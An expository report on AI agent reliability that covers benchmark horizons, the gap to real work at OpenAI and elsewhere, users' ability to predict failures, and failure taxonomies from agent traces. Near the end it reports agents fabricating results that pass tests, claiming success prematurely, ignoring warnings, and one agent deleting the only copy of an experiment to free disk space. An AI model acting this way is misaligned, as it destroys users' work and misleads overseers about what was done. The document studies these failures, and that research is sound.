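METR (2026) estimates that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length. Its whole revised set has fewer tasks than that, spread over lengths from about a second to more than 20 hours. The candidate values for a 12-hour agent's 99% horizon range from 37 seconds to ten minutes, or about four doublings. Testing at both ends and at each doubling between them would require five groups of 300, or about 1,500 short tasks.

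Even 300 tasks per group would give only a rough estimate. An agent that fails three of them has an observed success rate of 99%, but its true failure rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%. Repeating the same tasks can't replace adding new ones, because the agent may fail on a kind of task the testers never included. Testing against stricter standards takes far more data. Hamilton estimates that if agents fail about once in 10,000 tasks, telling the Weibull and logistic curves apart would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

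The tasks would also have to be almost free of mistakes. If 2% of them are broken or unfair, no agent can score above 98%, and the estimated 99% horizon of every agent is zero. That standard is hard to meet, given that almost half of τ-bench's airline tasks had errors. A firm with one kind of short job can more easily measure reliability without fitting a curve, by counting failures in several hundred varied cases of its own, provided that somebody can tell which results are wrong.

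## Success on benchmarks and success on real work

Benchmark designers write tasks that a person or program can score. In real work, an engineer who asks an agent to speed up a slow service may leave out much of what it needs to know, and may not be able to say beforehand what a good result looks like. Agents could do worse on such work for three reasons. They may lack context, such as a decision the team made last month. Their output may pass every test and still be something nobody wants to use. Or they may inconsistently fail at requests they would complete on another attempt.

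Unreliability in the narrow sense means inconsistency. Missing context is a separate problem, which fuller instructions would solve. An agent that always writes code its colleagues reject is not unreliable in this sense either, because its results are consistent.

### What OpenAI measured

In September 2026 OpenAI published success rates for the tasks its own researchers give to coding agents. Nobody had prepared these tasks for testing. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task succeeded, left out cases where the outcome was uncertain, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention.

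In its November report, OpenAI used an updated method and counted only successes without human help. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks.

Success also varied widely with the kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) places the breakdown between 1 August and 18 October. The table combines figures from OpenAI, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, and a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some rows are broad categories and others are single kinds of task, so they may overlap.

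| Kind of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing inference and serving code | 25% |

Inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users, has to fit into a large existing system. That probably makes working on it harder than watching a training run for problems. None of the eight success rates reaches 90%, the break-even point for unchecked work in the earlier job when a failure costs $900. Six exceed 33%, the break-even point when a failure costs $50.

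These rates could be too high or too low. TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct, and a classifier might count some of this work as a success. But a researcher may step in after changing their mind, which would make a competent agent look as if it needed help. Excluding tasks with unclear outcomes adds more uncertainty. If these were a fifth of all tasks and agents succeeded on 46% of the rest, the true success rate could be anywhere from 37% to 57%.

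### Naam's comparison with benchmark horizons

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues from these data in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that benchmarks greatly overstate the length of task an agent can handle. Among the models METR tested, the 80% horizon doubled with each gain of about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so he estimates newer models' horizons from their scores on that index. He then compares these estimates with the task lengths at which agents succeed 80% of the time inside two AI companies.

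At OpenAI that length is about 16 minutes, and the benchmark estimate is 33 times longer. At Google, which published a similar chart for a single period, the length is about nine minutes, and the benchmark estimate is 41 times longer. Naam had already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faults in the agents' tools. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than it would have on METR's trend, so the gap between it and the benchmark estimate is widening.

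Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to the code. Naam accepts that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. A researcher at OpenAI usually knows the code already, so a task that METR would count as three hours might take that researcher 20 minutes. If the full factor of ten applied, agents' real horizons would be only three to four times shorter than the benchmark estimates. That difference is about two doublings, or eight months of progress if horizons double every four months.

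Selection is harder to allow for, because OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to give agents. If they pick tasks they expect an agent to manage, the success rate overstates what agents could do across all research work. But a failed attempt often takes little of their time or effort, so they may also try tasks that will probably fail. A low success rate would then reflect the researchers' choice of unlikely tasks as well as the agents' limitations.

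Anthropic's measure covers all of its AI research and development, not just the tasks its staff delegate. By that measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad request under human supervision, and that some of the ratings came from Claude itself. None of the tasks Anthropic measured ran fully autonomously, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026).

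The mix of tasks also changed, and OpenAI warns that this may explain part of the rise in success. Researchers may have learned which requests suit an agent. However, the change in mix probably doesn't explain all of the rise. At the rates in the table, agents would succeed 25% of the time even if they worked only on inference and serving code, slightly above the 23% they achieved on two-to-four-hour tasks in March. This comparison is rough because the rates in the table may cover tasks of other lengths.

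Users may also have become more ambitious, which would hide some of the improvement. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, mostly by analyzing requests automatically. The share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. The researchers work for OpenAI or were its paid contractors.

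### How fast success on real work is rising

OpenAI's figures allow a rough estimate of the rate of improvement. If typical tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the geometric midpoints of their ranges), and success falls with task length along METR's logistic curve, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October. That is one doubling every five months, close to the recent pace on benchmarks. But the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16.

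Growth therefore looks fast at the 50% success rate and slow at 80%, much as it did for Claude Opus 4.5 on METR's tasks. The 16-minute figure happens to match Naam's, but it comes from extending a curve to lengths far below those of the tasks used to fit it. If the October success rate on the longer tasks were 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, and at 37% it would be under ten. The 50% horizon would stay between 2.1 and 2.3 hours in either case. The rise in the 50% horizon is thus fairly secure, provided the task mix did not change too much, but seven months of data on two groups of tasks can't establish that the 80% horizon has stalled.

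The size of the gap also depends on the success rate at which the horizon is measured. If GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon on METR's new tasks is a 40-hour working week, it is about 18 times the 2.2 hours estimated from OpenAI's data. That gap is still large, but it is little more than half the gap Naam finds at 80%. A firm that can use an agent that succeeds half the time therefore has less reason to discount benchmark results than a firm that needs an 80% success rate.

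Even with such short horizons, 27 of 28 researchers in an OpenAI poll preferred working with the latest internal model to working with both a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024, according to Infobae.

### Code that passes tests but not review

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, gives an agent a real problem from an open-source project and runs automated tests on its solution. METR (2026) checked whether passing those tests meant a project would accept the code. Four active maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI-generated patches for three of the benchmark's projects. They said whether they would accept each patch or ask for changes, and whether the main reason for any changes was that the patch didn't do its job, broke other code, or was poor quality.

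The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejections were over style, but The Decoder notes that many patches had basic functional errors and left the underlying problem unsolved.

Maintainers also reject patches written by people. METR included human-written patches already known to be good in its blind reviews. All of them passed the automated tests, but maintainers approved only 68%, according to LeadDev. METR used that figure as the standard for agents, so if maintainers approved 34% of an agent's test-passing patches, the agent would do half as well as people. After this adjustment, agents achieved about half of what their benchmark scores suggested, according to a summary on the developer news site daily.dev.

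The study covers only three projects, and the maintainers knew that their decisions were hypothetical. The agents also had no chance to revise their code in response to the reviewer's comments, as a human contributor normally would. METR found some evidence that code was improving more slowly by the maintainers' standard than by the benchmark's, but this result is weaker than the main one.

A later benchmark, FrontierCode, includes the maintainers' standard in its scoring. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, released it in June 2026. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), a vendor's account of the results, reports that the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the hardest subset. Cognition chose those tasks for their difficulty, so the score doesn't mean maintainers would reject 87% of an agent's ordinary work.

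Records of everyday programming also suggest that much of what agents write needs more work. *SWE-chat* (2026) collects about 18,000 sessions with coding agents from 707 public projects, up to September 2026. About 59% of the code the agents wrote ended up in a commit, a saved change to the project. In the Claude Code sessions that the researchers analysed, users responded to 46% of turns with a correction, a rejection or a report of failure. Some of the discarded code may have been good, since programmers often try an approach and then change their minds.

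Ordinary tests tend to miss some aspects of quality, such as security. In *SWE-chat*, changes written almost entirely by agents introduced 3.8 times as many security vulnerabilities per 1,000 added lines as changes written by people alone. People may rely on agents most in casual projects where they care less about security, so agents may not be responsible for the whole difference.

People and agents working together produce large amounts of code that projects accept. Epoch AI analysed 7,524 accepted changes to the public code of OpenAI's Codex, made between April 2025 and June 2026. It asked three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change without AI. On a small but growing share of working days, a single contributor produced work estimated at more than 24 hours. These estimates aren't based on timing people, and they don't show how much correction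 the agents needed.

### Freelance projects and professional documents

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI introduced in October 2025, tests agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay. The projects include architectural drawings, animation, games and data analysis, and the median project took a person 11.5 hours. Each agent receives the client's brief and files, and people judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. In the first results, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

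GDPval, which OpenAI introduced a month earlier, produced very different results. Experienced professionals from 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a legal brief or a sales forecast. Other professionals compared a model's work with a person's without knowing which was which. In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied in just under half of the comparisons. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 won or tied in 83%.

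The first results of both tests describe agents several generations older than today's. Comparing them is still useful because models of the same period did well on one test and almost completely failed the other. GDPval's tasks are shorter, and most involve producing documents, spreadsheets or slides. Many of the freelance projects require the agent to work with video, sound or three-dimensional designs and deliver a complete set of files. Success rates therefore vary widely across real work, and a score on either test is weak evidence of how well an agent would do the other kind of job.

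A high GDPval score also doesn't mean a firm could stop reviewing an agent's work. An agent's reports can be better than a person's on average and still contain wrong figures, and comparing two reports doesn't measure what such an error would cost.

### How much of the gap is inconsistency

METR's study of patches gives the clearest answer because maintainers reviewed the same patches that the tests had scored, so variation between runs cannot explain why a patch passed the tests but failed the review. The gap between test results and maintainers' judgments, about half of the benchmark score, comes partly from quality problems that the tests don't check for and partly from missing context, since an agent may not know a project's unwritten rules. The study can't show how much each cause contributes, because the maintainers' reasons describe what was wrong with a patch, not why the agent got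 it wrong.

In Naam's comparison, context could account for much more. If people who know the code are ten times faster than METR's newcomers, which is the highest estimate, familiarity explains a little over three of the roughly five doublings between benchmark and real horizons. The remaining two could come from any of the three causes, or from errors in OpenAI's classifier or the choice of tasks.

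GPT-5 did worse on GDPval when OpenAI shortened some of the instructions so that the model had to work out more of the context for itself. The freelance projects supply a full brief, so missing context probably explains less of the failure there. The researchers found that nearly half of the failed projects they examined were of poor quality and more than a third were incomplete, while others contained damaged or empty files. Neither test's headline score shows how often an agent that failed a task would have succeeded on another attempt. But an agent with an average success rate of 2.5% must fail most projects nearly every time, so inconsistency can have been only a small part of its problem.

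Programmers' conversations with agents are weaker evidence. In *SWE-chat*, agents asked for clarification in only 3.4% of turns, although users corrected them or reported problems far more often. Asking first might have prevented some of those errors. Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, studied 4,782 sessions in which software engineers used agents. In the third of sessions with at least three user messages, people moved between questions, planning, review and coding, a much wider mix than benchmarks contain. Titov then divided 700 benchmark tasks into several steps to resemble such conversations. This roughly doubled the cost but didn't consistently change the success rate. Spreading a task over several turns therefore doesn't seem to cause many failures by itself, as long as the agent eventually gets the information it needs.

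OpenAI's success rates don't distinguish failures caused by inconsistency from failures with other causes, because they don't show whether an agent would get the same result if it attempted the same request again. For GPT-5 on METR's tasks near its 50% horizon, perfect consistency would have removed about a third of all failures. If the same held for OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks, success would rise from 46% to about 64%.

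Even that would not mean that inconsistency causes a third of the gap between benchmarks and real work, because benchmark scores already include failures from inconsistency. Inconsistency widens the gap only if it is worse on real work, which none of these studies measures. A developer could test this by restoring a saved copy of a project and giving the agent the same request five times. If the agent failed every time, the developer could add the missing background and try again to separate failures caused by missing context from failures of capability.

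## Whether people can tell which tasks an agent will fail

A firm can make good use of an agent that often fails if the firm knows which tasks not to give it. OpenAI's success rates by kind of work offer some guidance, but agents failed about one time in five even at monitoring training runs, the kind of work they did best. A user would therefore need to predict which tasks an agent will fail within the same kind of work.

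### What sorting is worth

Take again the agent that succeeds on 80% of its $100 tasks, with a $30 review that catches every error. A user who can sort the tasks perfectly delegates the 80 in every 100 that the agent will get right, keeps the other 20 and reviews nothing. A user who can't sort them has to review all 100 results or accept 20 failures. The delegation formula gives these values per 100 tasks:

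| What the user does | A failure costs $900 | A failure costs $50 |
|---|---|---|
| Delegates only the 80 tasks the agent will get right | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Delegates everything and reviews everything | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Delegates everything and reviews nothing | −$10,000 | $7,000 |

Compared with the best alternative, perfect sorting adds $30 a task in the expensive job and $10 in the cheap one. In general, its value per task is the smallest of three amounts: the cost of a review (m), the expected loss from failures ((1 − p)·L), and the expected benefit from successes (p·b). In the expensive job, where a failure loses $900, sorting is worth $30 a task until the agent's success rate passes about 97%, then less because there are fewer failures to avoid. If a review in that job costs more than $80, perhaps because checking the work means redoing it, a user who can't sort gets no value from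 the agent.

Mediocre sorting isn't much use when failures are expensive. If the user withholds 20 tasks and the agent would have failed only 12 of them, the eight remaining failures cost $7,200, which is all that the 72 successes earn. To do as well as reviewing everything, the user would have to include 17 of the 20 failures among the withheld tasks. It is easier to sort roughly and review the doubtful cases. A user who can identify 40 suspect tasks that include all 20 failures, and reviews only those 40, earns $6,800.

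### Consultants on both sides of the frontier

People usually judge a task by how hard it would be for a person, which is a poor guide if an agent's strengths and weaknesses differ from a person's. The "jagged frontier" is the uneven boundary between what AI does well and what it does badly. Tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on either side of it. The term comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment and first appeared as a working paper in September 2023, according to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026).

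In the experiment, 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group worked without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short course on how to use it. About half worked through 18 tasks in developing and marketing a new shoe, which the researchers had found GPT-4 could do well. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster, and graders scored their answers about 30% higher.

The other consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet they received looked complete, but the interview notes contained details that changed the answer, and GPT-4 tended to miss them. Of the consultants without AI, 84.5% chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who had also taken the course. The gap between the last two groups could be due to chance. Graders who didn't know the right answer found the recommendations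 written with GPT-4 more coherent and persuasive, even when the recommendations were wrong.

The researchers designed the brand task so that GPT-4 would struggle, so the result doesn't show how often consultants meet such tasks. They also didn't ask the consultants to predict where GPT-4 would fail. But the consultants were working in their own field with the evidence in front of them, and many still didn't realise they should set the model's answer aside. If experts can't recognise a bad answer after reading it, they will probably find it even harder to predict which tasks will produce one.

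### Why a better model can be harder to predict

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 kinds of task. The revisions followed patterns, and the researchers trained a small language model to predict them.

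A more capable model can do worse in use if people misjudge which tasks it will fail. For example, one model might do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who sees the second model solve a multivariable problem may trust it with all mathematics, including the single-variable problems it gets wrong. It would then make more mistakes than the first model, even though it can do everything the first can.

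To test for this effect, Vafa and colleagues scored eight models on how well people's predicted beliefs matched the models' actual answers. They varied the weight on wrong answers, α. Each value of α corresponds to a user who delegates only when at least α/(1 + α) confident of success. If α is L/b, the loss from a failure relative to the benefit of a success, this threshold is the break-even rate in the delegation formula. GPT-4 scored highest of the eight at a threshold of 50% (0.569) but lowest at 99% (0.379), where Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored 0.392.

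This reversal is narrow. GPT-4 still scored highest at a threshold of 90%, which is the threshold for the $900 job, and lost its lead at 95%, where a failure costs 19 times what a success earns. The differences at 99% are also small. At 99%, the score depends almost entirely on people's confidence in answers that were wrong, which works out to slightly over 60% for both GPT-4 and Alpaca. Because the score is an average over errors, GPT-4 gets almost no credit for making fewer of them. People were thus slightly worse at anticipating GPT-4's mistakes, but they might still have encountered fewer by using it. The experiment also covers only what people infer from a single answer, while a regular user sees hundreds.

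### No safe region of easy tasks

A cautious user might delegate only easy tasks. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested whether this would work with 32 models, the newest of which were 2023 versions of GPT-4. The questions covered addition, anagrams, geography, science and reformatting text. The researchers scored each question's difficulty from 0 to 100, based on how likely people thought an average person was to get it wrong.

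Models made more mistakes on questions that people considered harder, so human judgement of difficulty was useful. But with few exceptions, models made mistakes at every level of difficulty. None of Meta's LLaMA models got even 60% of the easiest questions right. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. In science, though, its results were almost perfect on questions up to medium difficulty.

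Newer models also gave wrong answers to many questions that older models had left unanswered, which removed a useful warning. When Zhou and colleagues asked people to check the models' answers, cases where the model was wrong and the checker accepted its answer were rare only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams, where checking is simple.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) offers a theory of how such unevenness could persist as models improve. Gans imagines tasks along a line, with randomly scattered points where the model has the right answer. Between two points it has to interpolate, and its error is largest in the middle of a wide gap. He compares the gaps to the spans of a bridge. If half the spans are two metres long and half are eight, the average span is five metres. But someone crossing spends 80% of the distance on the long ones, so the span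 they are on averages 6.8 metres over the crossing. Users likewise encounter a model's weak areas more often than a count of those areas would suggest.

If there are λ points per unit of length, the average squared error on a randomly chosen task is 1/(3λ). A user who can't see the points should use the model only if they can tolerate an average error that large, while one who can see them benefits at any tolerance by using the model only where its error is small enough. Doubling the number of points halves the average error but leaves the gaps just as uneven relative to one another. In this theory, knowing where a model works is most valuable while the model is too inaccurate to use without that information, and becomes less valuable as the model improves. The table above shows the same pattern. However, Gans assumes that the points are scattered at random, whereas developers may be able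 to fill the widest gaps first.

### Whether agents are still jagged

These three experiments tested older models that answered questions without tools, whereas a current agent can run a program to add two numbers. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures by models from 2024, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Because they selected the examples, the collection doesn't show how common such failures were.

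Evidence on recent agents is less direct. In METR's tests, they occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy. *EmbodiedLab* (2026) tests seven agents on 35 tasks that require them to run experiments. Six succeeded less often on advanced experiments than on basic ones, as a person would expect. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest agent, succeeded more often on the advanced experiments (50.0%) than on the basic ones (38.9%). With so few tasks, the reversal may be chance, but if it is real, the strongest agent's failures are the hardest to predict from a task's difficulty.

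Some of the unevenness in agents' abilities follows patterns that users can learn. The agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) debugged software and ran large experiments without help, but they judged poorly which feedback to act on and struggled to find new approaches when their hypotheses failed. A research manager could therefore delegate the engineering and still choose the research direction. An agent that fails one of two similar debugging jobs would be harder to work around.

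### What users learn from experience

The main objection to this is that people learn what their tools can do. People know what calculators can do, for example, even though calculators are nothing like people. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, make this comparison to explain a result that surprised them. They showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The attempts included one, three or five errors, all on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, which would earn them 50 cents if it succeeded.

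People who had seen errors on easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who had seen errors on hard ones bid 25 cents, a difference that could be due to chance. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind strange failures as long as the pattern is clear. But people also seem to have learned too little from what they saw. If the tool kept succeeding at the rate they had observed, a chance to use it was worth 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five. Participants bid an average of 27 and 21 cents, so they undervalued the tool more when it had made fewer errors.

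Experience with an AI tool does not always correct false beliefs about what it can do. In the laboratory experiments in *Human Learning about AI* (2024), ChatGPT's success on mathematics problems was unrelated to how hard people found them. Participants still expected it to do better on problems that people find easier, even after they had seen many of its results.

The best evidence on people who use agents regularly comes from Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*. They identified 23 kinds of failure from Reddit posts and asked 73 experienced users about five kinds each. People who had experienced a kind of failure rated it as easier to notice than people who hadn't. Experience may make failures easier to notice, or people who notice a failure easily may be more likely to know they have experienced it. Failures that users considered more serious were also harder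 to notice, so users may learn least about the most serious ones.

Even experienced users had trouble recalling failures. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific one when asked for an example without prompting. Of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery or apology, 13 said they had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. A firm that asks its staff where an agent goes wrong will therefore get a poor list unless it keeps records. None of these studies followed people for months to see whether their predictions improved.

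Users wouldn't need to predict failures if agents asked for help whenever they needed it. Some do ask, but the discrimination scores in Princeton's tests show that an agent's stated confidence is a weak guide to which tasks it will fail. In the Reddit posts, Mittal and colleagues found 276 reports of agents taking consequential steps without asking and 81 of agents asking when they should have continued. People may be more likely to post about the first problem because it does more damage.

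People's abilities are uneven too, and firms still delegate work to them. Without AI, 15.5% of the consultants chose the wrong brand. But a manager can usually infer a lot about a colleague's abilities from a little evidence, because someone who can value a company can almost certainly add a column of figures. Such an inference may fail with an agent, so its user needs more evidence about each kind of task.

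### What a new model does to that knowledge

A new model makes some of that evidence out of date. Dell'Acqua and colleagues describe the frontier as expanding and changing, which makes its current position hard to know. In the Reddit posts, the share of reported failures that involved ignoring instructions or departing from a plan fell from 31% in January 2025 to 21% in June 2026. A growing share involved agents that kept running without making progress, wasted resources or stopped too early, so users who had learned to watch for ignored instructions would have needed to start watching for these failures. Mittal and colleagues suggest the mix changed because models got better at following instructions and users gave them larger tasks.

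Relearning which tasks an agent fails can take months. By the earlier 3/n rule, a firm needs about 30 error-free results for each kind of work to show that an agent fails less often than the break-even rate in the $900 job. A firm with ten kinds of work and 2,000 tasks a year would need about two months. Showing a failure rate below 1% for each kind would take a year and a half, and a newer model will probably be out by then. The firm can shorten this by keeping old tasks with known answers and running each new model on them before using it.

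Users who rely on memory can also miss improvements. Someone who stopped asking an agent for legal summaries after two bad ones has no reason to try again, so they won't find out if the next model writes them well.

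## How agents go wrong on tasks with many steps

Even if users can't predict which tasks an agent will fail, they may be able to learn how it usually fails and check for those problems. They can do this by reading its traces, the records of everything it read, wrote and did during each run. Traces can help explain a failure when the same bad result has several possible causes. *ProbeAgent* (2026), which describes a system for finding and explaining agents' failures, gives the example of a missing file. An agent may finish its analysis and never export the result, or it may try to save the file and fail. A benchmark would record both as the same failure, but they need different corrections.

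### How researchers build a taxonomy

The best-known list of failures, MAST, comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025). They studied teams of agents, in which one agent might write code and another review it. Human experts read 150 traces and grouped the failures they found into 14 kinds. They refined the definitions until people labelling traces independently mostly agreed. A language model then applied the labels to 1,642 traces.

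Researchers use a model for most of the labelling because doing it by hand is slow. In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) needed almost two hours to annotate and check each trace. At that rate, labelling the MAST collection by hand would have taken more than 3,000 hours.

Raw agreement makes labels look better than they are. Most kinds of failure are absent from most traces, so a labeller who always answered "absent" would usually be right. Researchers therefore report Cohen's kappa,

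κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. MAST's model labeller matched the experts 94% of the time, which sounds almost perfect, but its kappa was 0.77. Together these figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 74% agreement.

### What the main studies found

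Two studies look more closely at single agents. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined command-line coding agents across seven models and three scaffolds. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covered software engineering, computer use and biological data analysis.

| Study | Sample | Categories | Agreement | Most common problems |
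|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues | 1,642 traces | 14 in three groups | κ = 0.88 between people, 0.77 between model and people | System design 44%, coordination between agents 32%, checking of results 24% |
| Deshpande and colleagues | 841 errors in 148 traces | Three areas: reasoning, planning and execution | A second review changed 5–6% of steps | Wrong format or ignored instructions, 42% |
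| Zhao and colleagues | 1,184 failed runs | Grouped by what triggered the decisive error | κ = 0.78 to 0.94 | Errors of knowledge, such as misread evidence |
| Rahman and colleagues | 6,967 mistakes in 2,518 traces | 78 in ten families | κ = 0.77 on whether a run contains a mistake, 0.73 on where the first one is | Invalid actions |

The figures in the last column count different things. Deshpande and colleagues counted every error in a trace, between five and six on average, so their 42% is the share of errors that involved format or instruction-following, not the share of runs that failed because of them. About 44% of those errors had little impact. They had also added length limits and other constraints to the coding agent's instructions to provoke errors, which probably led it to break more instructions.

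Rahman and colleagues separated the mistakes that start a failure from those that follow from an earlier one. Invalid actions were the most common mistakes, but they mostly followed from earlier ones. Reasoning and planning errors more often started the failure, and they were the most likely to ruin the run. After a first mistake, agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never detected the error. Recovery depended on the task and the feedback available, not on the scaffold. Software agents often missed their own mistakes but recovered because their environment gave them plenty of feedback. Agents using a computer more often noticed that something was wrong but had too little feedback to recover.

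They also found that after a mistaken step, the next step was about 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong. This resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found when models saw their own earlier errors. But the ratio doesn't show how much of this is causal, because an agent working on a task that is too hard for it will make several mistakes in a row even if none causes the next.

Zhao and colleagues annotated failed runs and found that half had made the error that decided the outcome by step 7. Half had passed the point after which the agent never recovered by about step 12, and half had shown the first visible sign of trouble by about step 16. An agent therefore typically had around five steps after the deciding error in which it could still have saved the run, but there was usually no visible sign of trouble during those steps.

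The median decisive error came at step 7. The runs averaged about 35 steps and 34% succeeded, so if the risk of failure had been the same at every step, the median would have been about step 13. The earlier timing is consistent with a risk that falls during a task, but a mix of easy and nearly hopeless tasks would also produce it, as with METR's data.

*AgentDebug* classifies failures by the part of the agent in which they occur: memory, reflection, planning, action or the surrounding system. Giving agents feedback about the diagnosed root cause of a failure raised task success by 26% in relative terms across a simulated household, a simulated shop and GAIA. This is some evidence that the diagnoses identified real causes, although part of the gain could come from giving an agent a hint and another chance.

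### One failed run, step by step

*DeFA* (2026) traces a failure from Who&When, a public collection of failed runs by teams of agents. The task involved counting films by comparing two rankings. At step 12, an agent called WebSurfer retrieved a table of film rankings, which stayed in the conversation that served as the team's working memory. At step 16, a second agent, Assistant, used the table to compare the rankings and made a mistake. The team then planned only to report the number, and at step 19 it gave the wrong count as its answer.

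Someone checking this run would start from the wrong number at step 19, but that step only passed on an earlier result. The error could also have come from the table in step 12. If that table had been wrong or incomplete, step 16 could have compared bad data correctly. The checker has to read the table, redo the comparison and rule out every step in between. Both *DeFA* and the people who labelled the collection identify step 16 as the source of the error.

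The usual test is whether correcting one step would have made the run succeed, and *FALAT* (2026) defines a decisive error this way. Here more than one step meets this test, because correcting the number at step 19 would also have produced the right result. To choose between such steps, *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) tells its model labeller to prefer the first one at which the agent had enough information to proceed correctly and still introduced the error. A different rule could put the blame on a different step. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) accepts that experts may reasonably disagree, because they assume different ways of doing the task correctly.

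One could test the answer by correcting step 16 and having the agents continue from there several times. If they succeeded in four of five runs with the correction and one of five without it, step 16 would matter but would not fully explain the failure.

Current models are poor at finding the first mistake in an agent's run. Rahman and colleagues tested six, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. The highest accuracy was 26.8% on software runs and 32.3% on computer-use runs, and accuracy fell as traces got longer. A small model that the team trained on human labels did better than all six, so general training seems to have neglected this skill.

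Some of the worst mistakes don't lead to a failed task. In one run, an agent was building a project when the disk filled up. It deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment, and then finished the project. The benchmark scored the run as solved. A taxonomy based only on failed runs would leave this mistake out.

### Seven causes

The schemes overlap, and most of their categories fit under seven causes. Two more schemes help with the causes that are hardest to interpret. *AgentRx* (2026) uses a checklist to determine whether the agent's goal matched the user's and whether the agent already had the information it needed. *BenchTrace* (2026) uses the category "feedback blindness" for cases where an agent receives an explicit warning and goes ahead anyway.

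| Cause | Example | A matching category | What could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread instruction | The agent solves a different problem from the one it was given | Incorrect problem identification, from Deshpande and colleagues | Lack of skill alone |
| Lost context | The agent forgets an earlier result | Loss of conversation history, from Cemri and colleagues | Lack of skill alone |
| Wrong tool use | The agent prints a request to a search agent instead of sending it | Tool selection error, from Deshpande and colleagues | Lack of skill alone |
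| Failed recovery | The agent keeps repeating a step that doesn't work | Step repetition, from Cemri and colleagues | Lack of skill alone |
| Premature claim of success | The agent reports that it has finished when a file is missing | Incorrect verification, from Cemri and colleagues | Usually lack of skill, but its aims are in question if it had noted that the work was unfinished |
| Disregard of a known constraint | The agent ignores an explicit warning | Feedback blindness, from *BenchTrace* | Lack of skill if it lost track of the constraint, otherwise its aims are in question |
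| Gaming of the check | The agent makes up a result that passes the test | Fabricated success, from Rahman and colleagues | Lack of skill may explain why it couldn't do the task, but its aims are in question |

A trace often fits more than one row. In an example from Deshpande and colleagues, an agent printed an entire output although its instructions limited it to 500 characters. They classify this as a failure to handle context, but another labeller could say the agent disregarded a known constraint. The trace shows that the agent had received the limit, but not whether the limit affected what it chose to do. Their category of "goal deviation" is less worrying than its name suggests, because it mainly covers agents that get distracted by a fault or an invented fact and don't return to the task.

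The checklist in *AgentRx* helps narrow down why an agent failed. If the agent was working on the right problem and had all the information but still skipped a required step, the cause wasn't a misread instruction or missing information. It could still be carelessness, and whether such disregard ever amounts to misalignment is a separate question.

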